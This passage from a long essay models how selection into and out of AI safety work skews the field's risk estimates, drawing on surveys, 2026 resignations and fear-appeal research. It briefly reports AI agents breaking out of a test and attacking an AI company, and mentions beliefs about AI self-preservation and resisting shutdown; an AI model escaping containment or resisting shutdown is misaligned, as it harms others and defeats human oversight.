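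Whether a ceiling makes the field's average estimate more accurate also depends on the true risk. In this example, the average falls from 33% to 29% when pessimists stay out, which brings it closer to the truth if the risk is 10% and further away if it is 40%. People who think the field exaggerates the danger might welcome the ceiling, but only because they already have a view about the danger.

Surveying more members of the field won't remove selection bias. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review by the Forecasting Research Institute of its 2022 tournament, found that the median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual forecast. Combining forecasts works well when individual errors offset each other, but it can't remove a bias that the whole group shares because of how people joined it. *How to detect a biased sample using the Renyi divergence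 measure?* (2026) notes that estimates that ignore how a sample was chosen are typically inconsistent, meaning that they don't converge on the right value even as the sample grows.

People also learn things by working in a field, so its members might be right to disagree with outsiders. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* considers this problem in forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. People who expect it soon are more likely to go into AI research, and even more likely to work directly on building it. In the forecasts examined, the median person doing that work expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. Either selection or expertise could produce this gap, and AI Impacts concedes the two are hard to tell apart.

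It compares experts with a hypothetical group of random people who have become equally well informed. This is a better standard than the opinion of people who have never studied the subject, but nobody can survey such a group. Estimates of AI risk are ambiguous in the same way. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. These researchers may have thought about the risks because they were already worried, or become worried by thinking about them.

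Past forecasts don't show which group to trust. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who worried less about extinction than the AI experts did, were worse at predicting AI progress. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%. Across four measures of progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%.

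This counts somewhat against the superforecasters' confidence that AI will stay manageable, but the danger also depends on how well people control the systems they build. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. So we have no good reason to treat the field's departure from the population's average as a mistake.

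## What happens to the spread and the extremes of opinion inside the field?

A ceiling on the risk estimates of people who join the field can remove most of the people with extreme views while barely changing the field's average. The remaining members agree more closely, and outsiders may take their agreement as evidence about the risk when it partly reflects who joined.

### One population, two fields

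The table again uses potential entrants whose estimates follow Beta(1,4). One-sided entry is proportional to p, and inverted-U entry is proportional to p(1−p). Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when the longer tail is on the high side.

| | Potential entrants | One-sided entry | Inverted-U entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20% | 33% | 29% |
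| Standard deviation | 16.3 points | 17.8 points | 16.0 points |
| Skewness | 1.05 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Share below 5% | 19% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Share above 50% | 6% | 19% | 11% |
| Share above 90% | 0.01% | 0.046% | 0.0055% |

One-sided entry increases the standard deviation because most potential entrants have similarly low estimates and few of them join, which leaves a group whose estimates are spread more evenly. The inverted U also keeps out most people with very low estimates, but it discourages people with very high ones, so the standard deviation ends up slightly below where it started.

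Skewness falls in both fields because the typical member's estimate is closer to 50%, so the high estimates are no longer so far above the rest. It falls less under the inverted U, where most members' estimates are still well below 50%.

The two fields differ most in their share of people with estimates above 90%. Compared with potential entrants, such people are 4.6 times as common in the one-sided field and about half as common in the inverted-U field. In this population, the inverted-U field over-represents people with estimates between 16% and 84% and under-represents everyone else.

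Under Beta(1,4), almost no potential entrants have risk estimates above 90%. The distribution fitted earlier to the 2023 survey of AI researchers has more people at both extremes. With that distribution, the standard deviation among potential entrants is 23 points, and about 11 in 1,000 are above 90%. One-sided entry raises these figures to 26 points and about 63 in 1,000, while the inverted U lowers them to 22 points and about 7 in 1,000. The field's mean differs by 14 points between the two entry curves, but the share of people above 90% differs by a factor of nine.

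Whether opinion becomes more or less divided also depends on the scale. One-sided entry widens the spread in percentage points but narrows it in log-odds, where the standard deviation falls from 1.39 in the Beta(1,4) population to 0.96. Under the inverted U, it falls to 0.93. The log-odds spread narrows because estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% are far apart in log-odds, though close together as percentages, and most people who hold them don't enter the field under either curve.

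### Bell curves and strict limits

With a normal population and a bell-shaped entry curve, both in log-odds, the spread always falls. If σ is the population's standard deviation and w the width of the entry curve, the variance inside the field is

σ²w² / (σ² + w²)

which is smaller than σ² for any finite w. The position of the peak doesn't appear in the formula. Opinion narrows by the same amount whether people are most likely to join at 10% or at 60%. For a population with a σ of 2.3, a curve of width 5 reduces the standard deviation to 2.1, a width of 2.3 reduces it to 1.6, and a width of 1 reduces it to 0.9.

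Biologists use the same formula for stabilizing selection, which favours intermediate values of a trait. *The evolution of group differences in changing environments* gives birth weight as the textbook example, since very light and very heavy babies are less likely to survive. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* explains that if a population's average is already at the best value, this kind of selection only reduces the variation around it. Similarly, a field's average opinion could be unbiased even if the field contains too few people at either extreme.

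The narrowing happens with any log-concave entry curve, meaning one whose logarithm never bends upward, and not only with an exact bell curve. Saumard and Wellner (2014), in *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity*, list the normal curve, a strict window and the logistic density among their examples, and the logistic density is p(1−p) written in log-odds. The Brascamp–Lieb inequality, which *Fast Score-Based Sampling via Log-Concave Reductions* (2025) sets out, limits the variance of any distribution whose log density bends downward at least at a given rate. For a normal population that rate is 1/σ², and multiplying by a log-concave entry curve can only add to the bend, so the variance among entrants can't exceed σ².

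One-sided entry proportional to p is also log-concave, so it can't widen the spread of log-odds in a population where they are normally distributed. Entry proportional to e^(kL), where L is the log-odds, is the borderline case, and it shifts the whole distribution upward without changing its variance.

A strict floor and ceiling remove both tails. If the floor is half a standard deviation above the population's mean and there is no ceiling, the standard deviation inside the field is 52% of the population's. Adding a ceiling at 1.5 standard deviations above the mean reduces it to 28%.

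The real field doesn't have one strict window for everybody. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, asking how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been for each of two AI-related reasons. The 44 who replied gave answers from about 2% to 98%, with medians of 20% for one question and 30% for the other. A drastically worse future needn't involve extinction, so these numbers aren't risk estimates in the usual sense, but they still show wide disagreement among people who had all joined the field.

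More recent public estimates are also far apart. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) cites an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Outsiders may hear more from the high end of this range than from the low end. Bensinger noticed that respondents with high estimates left many more substantive comments than the rest, and he didn't know why. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put one of these risks above 10%. In the survey, 11 of the 19 people in the closest matching group did. Opinion may have shifted in the meantime, or Bensinger, who worked in the field, may have overestimated how worried his colleagues were.

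### When the field splits in two

The field can't have two separate clusters of opinion if the population distribution and the entry curve are both log-concave on the same scale, because their product is also log-concave and so has only one peak. Two clusters can appear if the potential entrants are already divided, or if different kinds of people respond to high risk in opposite ways.

Some people treat a high estimate as a call to act. Gowers reports that Tsimerman wants everyone to help, although Tsimerman expects an international treaty to do far more for safety than mathematicians could. Others might treat the same estimate as a reason to quit. Within each group, entry into the field can follow a simple pattern as the estimate increases, but total entry can fall and then rise again.

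Suppose half of the potential entrants join the field if their risk estimate is between 10% and 40%, but give up hope above that. The other half would leave a good career only for an emergency, so they join only if their estimate is above 70%. If the estimates in both halves are distributed like those of the surveyed AI researchers, about five sixths of the field will be in the lower group, with an average estimate of 22%. The other sixth will average 82%, and nobody will be between 40% and 70%. The field's average will be 33%, which describes neither group well.

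This example has sharp limits, and gradual ones would often fill the gap. A second peak appears only if, as estimates increase, the chance of joining rises faster in percentage terms than the number of potential entrants falls. In the Beta(1,4) population, that number falls by about 6% per percentage point at an estimate of 50%, and by about 10% at 70%. Few plausible motives would make the chance of joining rise more steeply than that. Two clusters are much easier to get from a population where a fair number of people have high estimates.

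People who might enter the field may already be divided. Field found that AI experts' beliefs fall into two groups. One group sees AI as a controllable tool that people can always switch off, and the other sees it as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the few safety researchers in his sample averaged 1.3 for the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while academics averaged 2.9. If nearly everyone who joins the field comes from the second group, the field looks united because people in the first group work elsewhere, and selection hides a split that already existed.

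Field's data don't establish that the distribution of risk estimates has two peaks. His clusters are sets of beliefs that tend to go together, and beliefs can be strongly correlated without dividing people into two camps.

### What an outsider can learn from the field's average

Suppose potential entrants' estimates are normally distributed in log-odds around the true risk, so their average log-odds is correct. An outsider sees only the estimates of people in the field and tries to infer the true risk from their average. How well this works depends on how much the field's average changes when the true risk changes.

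If the true log-odds rise by a small amount δ, the number of potential entrants at log-odds L changes in proportion to 1 + δ(L−μ)/σ², where μ is the population's mean. This is another weighting, so the covariance formula for selection bias applies to it, and the field's average moves by

δ × (variance inside the field) / σ²

The field's average therefore follows the truth at a rate equal to the ratio of the two variances. When entry is proportional to e^(kL), the rate is 1, so the field is always too worried by the same amount, and someone who knew that amount could subtract it. With a floor half a standard deviation above the mean and no ceiling, the rate is 0.27. Adding a ceiling 1.5 standard deviations above the mean lowers it to 0.08.

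In the next table, σ is 2.3, the floor is 14%, and the ceiling, in the cases that have one, is 62%. These limits lie 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations above the mean when the true risk is 5%, and they stay fixed when the true risk changes. The averages are mean log-odds converted back to percentages.

| True risk | Field's average, no ceiling | Field's average, with ceiling | Share who join, no ceiling | Share who join, with ceiling |
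|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 28% | 11% | 10% |
| 5% | 42% | 30% | 31% | 24% |
| 20% | 55% | 33% | 57% | 37% |
| 50% | 70% | 36% | 78% | 37% |

When the true risk rises from 1% to 50%, the average estimate in the field with a ceiling rises by only 8 points, though the field's membership changes much more. As people become more worried, some who were near the ceiling pass it and stay out, while others who were below the floor join.

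The field's size isn't a reliable guide to the risk either. The share of people who join would keep rising with the risk if very high estimates didn't put anyone off. But if people stay out when their estimates are so high that the work seems futile, the share is the same at a risk of 20% as at 50%, because the loss of these people cancels out the gain from others who now think the risk is high enough to work on. In reality, the field's size also depends on how much money there is for hiring.

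Agreement among members makes the average estimate look more informative than it is. In the field with a ceiling, when the true risk is 5%, an outsider who polled 100 members and treated them as a random sample would calculate a narrow 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 33%. The true risk is far below that interval, and any true risk from 1% to 20% would have produced an average in the same range.

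Even an outsider who knew the floor and the ceiling exactly would not learn much about the true risk from polling the field. Each member provides only a fraction of the information that a randomly chosen potential entrant would, and that fraction equals the same ratio of variances. Polling 100 members would be about as useful as polling 8 random potential entrants, or 27 if there were no ceiling.

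These figures assume that people's errors are independent and that the population is right on average, so they make the outsider's task look easier than it is. They also leave out anything people learn after they join. To account for that learning, an outsider would need to examine the members' evidence, because the members would agree even without it.

### People who reconsider

After joining, people reconsider whether the work is worth doing when a contract ends, a project fails or a new model comes out. If they apply the same curve each time, the effects multiply. The table starts again from Beta(1,4) and gives the mean risk estimate of those who remain, with the standard deviation in brackets.

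| Rounds of selection | One-sided, p each time | Inverted U, p(1−p) each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% (16 points) | 20% (16 points) |
| 1 | 33% (18 points) | 29% (16 points) |
| 3 | 50% (17 points) | 36% (14 points) |
| 10 | 73% (11 points) | 44% (10 points) |

After ten rounds, one-sided selection produces Beta(11,4) and the inverted U produces Beta(11,14). Estimates vary less within each group than in the population it came from, but the two groups center on very different values. About 4% of the one-sided group put the risk above 90%, compared with practically nobody in the inverted-U group.

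Ten full rounds are too strong for a real career, since someone at 90% would be only 36% as likely to stay each time as someone at 50%. Suppose the tendency is much weaker, with the chance of staying each year proportional to the tenth root of p(1−p). A person at 90% is then only 10% less likely to stay in any one year than a person at 50%, a difference few managers would notice. After ten years, the effect equals one full round.

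Yudkowsky described the one-sided version in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). Physicists can cool a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. He suggested that groups become more fanatical in a similar way, because the doubters leave first after a failed prophecy or a scandal and can no longer restrain the believers. In one of his examples, a few social democrats on a mailing list insulted the libertarians until most of the libertarians quit, and the list's politics shifted to the left.

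His examples are anecdotes, and they don't show how much of the change came from people leaving and how much from people changing their minds. But they show which way a group's opinion is likely to shift when only one side leaves. If optimists and pessimists both leave AI safety, the group becomes more moderate and loses the people who would argue for either extreme.

Departures can also mislead people about how discouraged the remaining members are. In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) point out that former prisoners reoffend less often as time passes. This could happen because each of them gradually reforms, but it would also happen if some were incorrigible and the others had reformed from the start, because the incorrigible ones would soon reoffend and drop out of the count.

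We can apply this to safety researchers with invented numbers. Half of the newcomers are prone to despair and have a 30% chance of leaving each year, and the other half have a 5% chance. In the first year, 17.5% of the group leave. In the sixth year, only 9.5% of the remaining researchers leave, although nobody has become more hopeful. An organisation that saw its turnover fall by nearly half might wrongly conclude that morale had improved.

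### When estimates change after people join

The discussion so far has assumed that each person's estimate stays the same. If estimates rise after people join, a ceiling can keep the rise from showing in the field's average. Vaupel and Yashin give the example of a fish species whose three-year-olds and four-year-olds have about the same average weight. Each fish may still be gaining weight if the heaviest ones die.

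Suppose a field has eight people, whose risk estimates are 10%, 20% and so on up to 80%, with an average of 45%. Over the next year, bad news raises every estimate by ten points. The person now at 90% decides the work is futile and leaves, while someone whose estimate has just reached 10% joins. The estimates again run from 10% to 80% and average 45%, so an annual survey would show no change, even though everyone in the field had become more worried.

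Newcomers and departures both hold the average down. It would have risen to 50% if the person at 90% had stayed, or if that person had left and nobody had joined. In either case, the average would have risen by only half of the ten points that each person's estimate rose.

A floor hides good news in the same way. If every estimate falls by ten points, the person who started at 10% no longer sees a reason to stay, and someone who started at 90% may now see enough hope to join. The average is again 45%. Under one-sided entry, only the floor has this effect, so the field's average understates falls in estimated risk more than it understates rises. With both a floor and a ceiling, the average can stay steady while individual estimates move a lot in either direction. Detecting these changes would require a survey that questions the same people every year, including those who have left the field.

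## Do people with very high estimates actually stay out or leave?

Surveys show fairly clearly that few people who dismiss the danger work in AI safety, but they show much less about people who think catastrophe is nearly certain. None of the main surveys included a question for safety researchers on whether they thought their work was futile, or for outsiders on whether believing it was futile had kept them out. The other evidence comes from a few careers and resignation letters, and most of it shows alarmed people changing what they do about the danger rather than giving up.

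### Worry and familiarity

Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, and 111 answered. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale among safety researchers, 3.3 among academics and 3.6 among industry staff.

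Experts who knew the safety literature were more concerned. Field asked experts about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The better people knew the idea, the less they agreed that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The gap was wider for "scalable oversight", ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among experts who knew that subject, 15% thought people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

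Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, chosen at random, and reading it hardly changed their views. But the effect of a few minutes of reading is weak evidence about the effect of years in the field.

How many people count as unworried depends heavily on which question they are asked. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) takes its headline figure from a survey *Nature* covered that month. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Both figures could be right, because people often agree that a danger deserves attention even when something else worries them more.

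Only one of Field's statements comes close to the view that safety work is futile: "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time." Just 17% agreed. Safety researchers agreed slightly more than industry staff on average (2.1 versus 1.9), but the sample included only about ten safety researchers, so the difference means little. People could also agree with the statement either because they think safety work is hopeless or because they think it is a nuisance.

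An older survey came closer to asking about the prospects of alignment research. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports 2024 responses from about 125 alignment researchers recruited through posts on two internet forums. They generally did not believe that alignment research was on track to solve the problem or that it covered the plausible approaches well. Roughly two thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development.

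These researchers were working in their field even though they doubted it would succeed. That is good evidence against a crude version of the ceiling, in which people quit as soon as they expect failure. But we can't infer much from it about people who put the risk at 95% or 99%, because a researcher who puts it at 40% could easily think that the field is behind schedule. Anyone who had already despaired and left would also probably not have answered.

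One result from the same survey fits the idea that hope keeps people in the field. Respondents who led alignment organisations scored much higher than the others on general optimism, measured with questions such as whether they saw themselves as optimists. But optimists probably start more organisations in every line of work, and a cheerful person can still have a high risk estimate.

### Estimates among the field's leaders

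Surveys of people in the field can at least show whether very high estimates are rare there. Some respondents to Bensinger's 2021 survey gave very high estimates, but he warned that respondents might have adjusted their answers because they knew he worked at MIRI and was very worried himself.

The organisers of a 2026 summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked attendees in February for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and 59 people let them publish their answers. These ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

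We can compare these answers with what different entry curves would produce if potential entrants resembled the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The last row uses the researchers' own percentages, and the two rows above it use the Beta distribution we fitted to those percentages earlier.

| | Mean estimate | People out of 59 at 70% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | 34% | 9 |
| Model: entry proportional to p | 49% | 15 |
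| Model: entry proportional to p(1−p) | 35% | 5 |
| Model: floor at 10%, no ceiling | about 32% | 6 |

People with low estimates are missing from the summit. Half of the AI researchers gave 5% or less, but nobody at the summit went below 5%. At the high end, the answers are some evidence against the idea that the chance of joining keeps rising in proportion to p. But the inverted U and simple floor models predict nearly the same mean, and their predictions for the number of people at 70% or above differ by only one. The summit had more people in that range than either model predicts, so these answers provide no evidence that pessimists are missing.

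The comparison is rough because the summit's question covered every cause of extinction, not just AI, and its answers came more than two years after the researchers'. Leaders may also differ from the rest of the field. The organisers chose whom to invite, and critics complained that the guests came mostly from one social circle, naming the groups around MIRI and the campaign for a pause among those outside it. If some of the people with the highest estimates weren't invited, a survey of the guests would make such estimates look rarer than they are, even if futility had kept no one out of the field.

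Attendees could each choose up to three areas of work that they thought needed more money. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and only 15% chose technical safety research.

### What a worried audience wanted

People who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard in March 2026 were already far more worried than AI researchers. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median risk estimate rose from about 50% to 70%. The median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. The attendees' mean estimate rose by only about six points.

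As the estimates rose, the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%. Support might have fallen if higher estimates made people feel that action was pointless, so this is mild evidence against a ceiling anywhere near 50–70%.

The evidence is only mild because agreeing with a statement doesn't commit anyone to act, and nobody asked the audience whether they would consider working on the problem. The question about risk assumed "unimpeded" AI companies, so a high answer could also be an argument for impeding them. Soares, who co-wrote the study, had just spent the evening explaining why the danger is so great.

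The event also showed how quickly people's estimates can change. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, the average estimate rose by 12 points and nobody's fell. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. If one evening can move newcomers that far, some of the gap between safety researchers and everyone else may come from what people hear after they join. That weakens the evidence for selection at the low end, though it doesn't explain why so few unworried people turn up to begin with.

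Familiarity with the arguments made no difference to the audience's estimates before the talk, unlike in Field's survey. This is probably because people who weren't worried didn't attend, whether or not they knew them. Soares and his co-author, the physicist Greg Kestin, add that career choice may also bias the comparison group, because people who expect AI to go badly may be less willing to become AI researchers.

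### "A little less hard"

Yudkowsky gave the clearest first-hand account of effort falling as a risk estimate rises. He wrote in 2022 that he had fought hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, and had partly burned himself out doing so. He now thought the chance was close to zero, and he was taking some time partly off and trying "a little less hard". He explained this with the logistic success curve, saying that the times that matter most are when the curve is steep.

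The p(1−p) model predicts that his effort would fall, but by much more than it did. At 99.5%, the estimate he gave a reporter in 2025, p(1−p) is about a fiftieth of its value at 50%. He said he also eased off because he was tired and felt he had done enough to be a little kind to himself. Exhaustion would have slowed him down whatever he thought of the odds.

He didn't leave either. In 2022 he had little faith in persuasion, and he expected that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world a year or so later. By 2025 he and Soares had written a book urging the world to stop everyone from building superintelligence. MIRI also turned from research to campaigning, and its president now gives talks like the one at Harvard.

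Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99%, has also kept working on AI safety. He had worked on it for years before he published that figure in 2024. Field grouped his survey statements using a classification of objections to AI safety that Yampolskiy published in 2021.

Both men are better evidence about staying than about joining. Yudkowsky was already working in the field when he thought the odds of catastrophe were about even. By the time his estimate reached the top of the range, he had an institute, a reputation and a circle of colleagues, and no other work would have used his knowledge as well. A 25-year-old with the same estimate would have to give up some other career to start, which could keep that person out even if veterans give up very little by staying. Well-documented cases of people who were nearly certain of catastrophe before they joined the field would be much more informative,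 but they are hard to find.

### Pessimism that redirects people

Donors can change direction more easily than researchers. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) sees a "disturbingly high probability" that alignment research will not succeed before superintelligent AI arrives, and therefore favours advocacy for government regulation to pause or slow AI development. The donor had also become more willing to give to AI safety, after deciding that they had given existential risk too low a priority for emotional reasons. Pessimism about research shifted this donor's money within the cause, much as it shifted MIRI's staff.

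Rising estimates can also strengthen someone's commitment. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who works for an AI safety organisation and used to put the risk at 5–15%, mostly on gut feeling. Then AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The writer now regards a serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds, and feels "more confident that what we're trying to do is worthwhile".

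This person hasn't become nearly certain of catastrophe, though. They think society will probably leave the default path, so their overall estimate may still be below 50%, where even an inverted U is rising. In 2022 they read a list by Yudkowsky of reasons to expect disaster and found it intellectually convincing. By their account, they did little about it because it didn't feel real, rather than because they despaired. They became involved in AI safety later, and as they read more they came to prefer a more moderate view of the danger.

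### Why people resigned in 2026

Newspapers often present resignations from AI companies as signs of hopelessness. The letters mostly give other reasons.

Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, is the closest example of a safety researcher walking away from the field. He had led the company's Safeguards Research Team, whose work included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. According to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that employees faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He thought the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He hoped to study poetry and practise "courageous speech". *AI safety leader says 'world is in peril'* adds that he planned to move back to the UK and "become invisible".

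Sharma gave no risk estimate and didn't claim that safety work was futile. The reasons he gave concern integrity and how he wanted to live. Someone who had lost hope might give the same reasons, so his letter doesn't rule out futility as a motive, but treating it as evidence of that motive would mean adding something he didn't write. An OpenAI researcher who resigned the same week objected to the company's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT, a reason even less related to extinction risk.

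Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". He also said he was leaving the industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). But Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his job was to make AI more capable rather than safer. Someone who thinks capabilities work is dangerous can reduce the danger by stopping.

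Coxon also argued against giving up. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he asks researchers at AI companies whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he wrote that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI models' capabilities. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* describes him becoming a prominent independent critic very quickly. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development. If AI safety includes policy work, Coxon arguably joined the field when he quit.

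Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he gave up his equity by leaving two months before any of it would have vested. That makes his alarm more credible, but it doesn't show how much good he expected the protest to do, because people also make sacrifices for their conscience.

Steven Adler's earlier departure from OpenAI follows a similar pattern. He left calling the race to build highly capable AI a very risky gamble, and said that no company had a solution to alignment. Vice's *Another OpenAI Researcher Quit and Said He's Pretty Terrified* described him as not very hopeful. Yet he ended by asking AI companies to be candid about the safety regulation they would need, which suggests he thought something could still help.

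Many equally worried people stay. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He still leads alignment science there. Nolan also reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow AI development deliberately. Samuel Marks, who leads another team at Anthropic, wrote that the more senior AI developers' employees are, the more concerned they are. If the most worried staff usually left, we would expect senior staff to be less worried. But Marks was giving his impression, not a measurement, and the one estimate we have from this group, Hubinger's "greater than 10%", is far from near-certainty.

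Some people have left because they feared their work would make things worse, rather than because they thought it was futile. In *changing the world for the worse*, the writer describes quitting a job in effective altruism in the month that FTX collapsed. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors. The writer's reasons at the time were burnout and disillusion. A friend later suggested that the best thing for somebody who takes AI risk seriously might be to stop working on AI at all, and the writer found that this put the decision into words. People who fear making things worse believe their work does affect the outcome, and they could decide to leave at almost any risk estimate.

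### How strong the evidence is for each side

There is fairly strong evidence for the rising side of the entry curve, where higher estimates make people more likely to join the field. Safety researchers are much more worried than other AI experts in every survey that compares them, and almost nobody in the field gives an estimate close to zero. Selection doesn't explain the whole difference, because people also become more worried after joining. Even a low estimate seems to be enough for some people to work in the field. The writer who was moved by the Hugging Face attack had been working in it with an estimate of 5–15%, and one of the people who answered Bensinger gave about 2%.

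The evidence that participation falls at very high estimates is weak. One very prominent pessimist reduced his effort slightly and said the odds were part of the reason. None of the people who resigned in 2026 said they were leaving because nothing could be done, and the summit had no obvious shortage of people with estimates above 70%. It is therefore unlikely that people already in the field leave once their estimates pass some level well below 90%. Above 90%, the only evidence is a few famous people who have stayed, and they may not be representative because they became famous by staying.

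Pessimism in the field may be growing. *Have we already lost?* reports that the question in its title had become noticeably more prominent by spring 2026. Its author still answered no, but had grown more pessimistic since 2024. If many people in the field come to answer yes, the next few years will show whether they leave.

We know least about the people who never joined. Someone who reads an alarming book, decides that nothing can be done and keeps working as an accountant won't leave a resignation letter explaining why, and surveys of safety researchers won't reach them. Surveys of AI researchers could reach a few. If about 1% of the 1,321 people who answered the 2023 question put the risk above 90%, that is 13 people. Even if about half of those 13 said they had considered safety work, the true share among all AI researchers with estimates that high could be anywhere from about a quarter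 to three quarters.

Someone who stayed out of AI safety might not know why, or might have a reason other than thinking the work futile. Safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) said one of the movement's mistakes was putting people off by pushing weird or extreme views. Some of those people will have rejected the claim that everyone is going to die, and others may have believed it and seen no point in joining. The two groups look the same from the outside because neither works on AI safety.

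## Does hopelessness reduce action against other large threats?

Hardly anyone has asked people why they stayed out of AI safety, but psychologists have studied how people respond to other dangers, from tooth decay to nuclear war, for more than seventy years. Their work gives an indirect test of the falling side of the entry curve. If a high probability of disaster discouraged people by itself, the people most convinced that nuclear war was coming should have done the least to prevent it. But if people give up only when they think they can't affect the outcome, a high risk estimate would keep someone out of AI safety only if they also believed they couldn't help.

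### Messages that frighten too much

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach reported an experiment in which ninth-grade pupils heard lectures about brushing their teeth. A very threatening lecture that dwelt on oral cancer worked less well than a much milder one. Janis and others later proposed that fear's effect follows an inverted U, in which moderate fear motivates people but strong fear makes them stop listening, avoid the subject or find fault with the message. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Scared stiff* (1986), an article advising peace activists on how to recruit, notes that textbooks still cited the tooth-brushing study well into the 1970s, although later experiments gave the inverted U little support.

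*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, people who received the more frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on attitudes, intentions or behaviour than the comparison group. This modest but fairly reliable effect puts about 61% of them above the comparison group's average.

To test the inverted U, Tannenbaum and colleagues used only experiments with at least three levels of fear, because researchers may differ in what they call moderate. In the 21 samples that remained, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05). They conclude that extra fear stops helping beyond some point but doesn't backfire. If entry into AI safety followed the same pattern, it would rise with risk estimates and then level off. But the 95% confidence interval for the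 difference runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so a drop large enough to cancel the whole average benefit of fear is still possible.

The communication researcher Kim Witte offered another explanation for why frightening messages sometimes fail. In her model, people who recognise a serious threat try to control the danger if they think they can do something about it. Otherwise they try to control their fear, for instance by deciding that the message is exaggerated. Which they do depends on whether they believe that the recommended action works (response efficacy) and that they could carry it out (self-efficacy). The belief that AI safety work is futile is mainly a lack of response efficacy. Someone could also stay out of the field because they think the research is useful but too hard for them, a belief that may be unrelated to their risk estimate.

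Experiments partially support Witte's model. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages had an effect of 0.43 when they assured people they could respond effectively and 0.21 when they didn't, so the messages worked even without the assurance. A stricter analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, *Threatening communication* (2013), included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. It found that threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect of 0.31.

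Individual experiments have produced conflicting results. In one with 555 participants, a frightening message raised intentions by 0.81 standard deviations when efficacy was high and had no effect when it was low. But in a 1966 experiment, strong fear outperformed moderate fear most in the low-efficacy group, by 1.06 standard deviations, the reverse of what Witte's model predicts.

The two meta-analyses may conflict less than they seem to. Most people already believe that seat belts and toothbrushes work, so leaving out an assurance that they do doesn't persuade anyone that action is useless. People who hear no assurance are still much more hopeful than someone who thinks nothing can prevent an AI catastrophe.

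### A likely threat or a hopeless one

A message can also frighten people by describing how terrible a harm would be, without making it seem more likely. People who disagree about AI risk mostly agree that extinction would be terrible, so the effect of the stated probability is more relevant here. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 for messages that stressed only the audience's own chance of harm and 0.23 for messages that stressed only the severity of the harm. The 0.43 estimate comes from just 20 samples and is imprecise, but it doesn't suggest that a higher probability discourages people.

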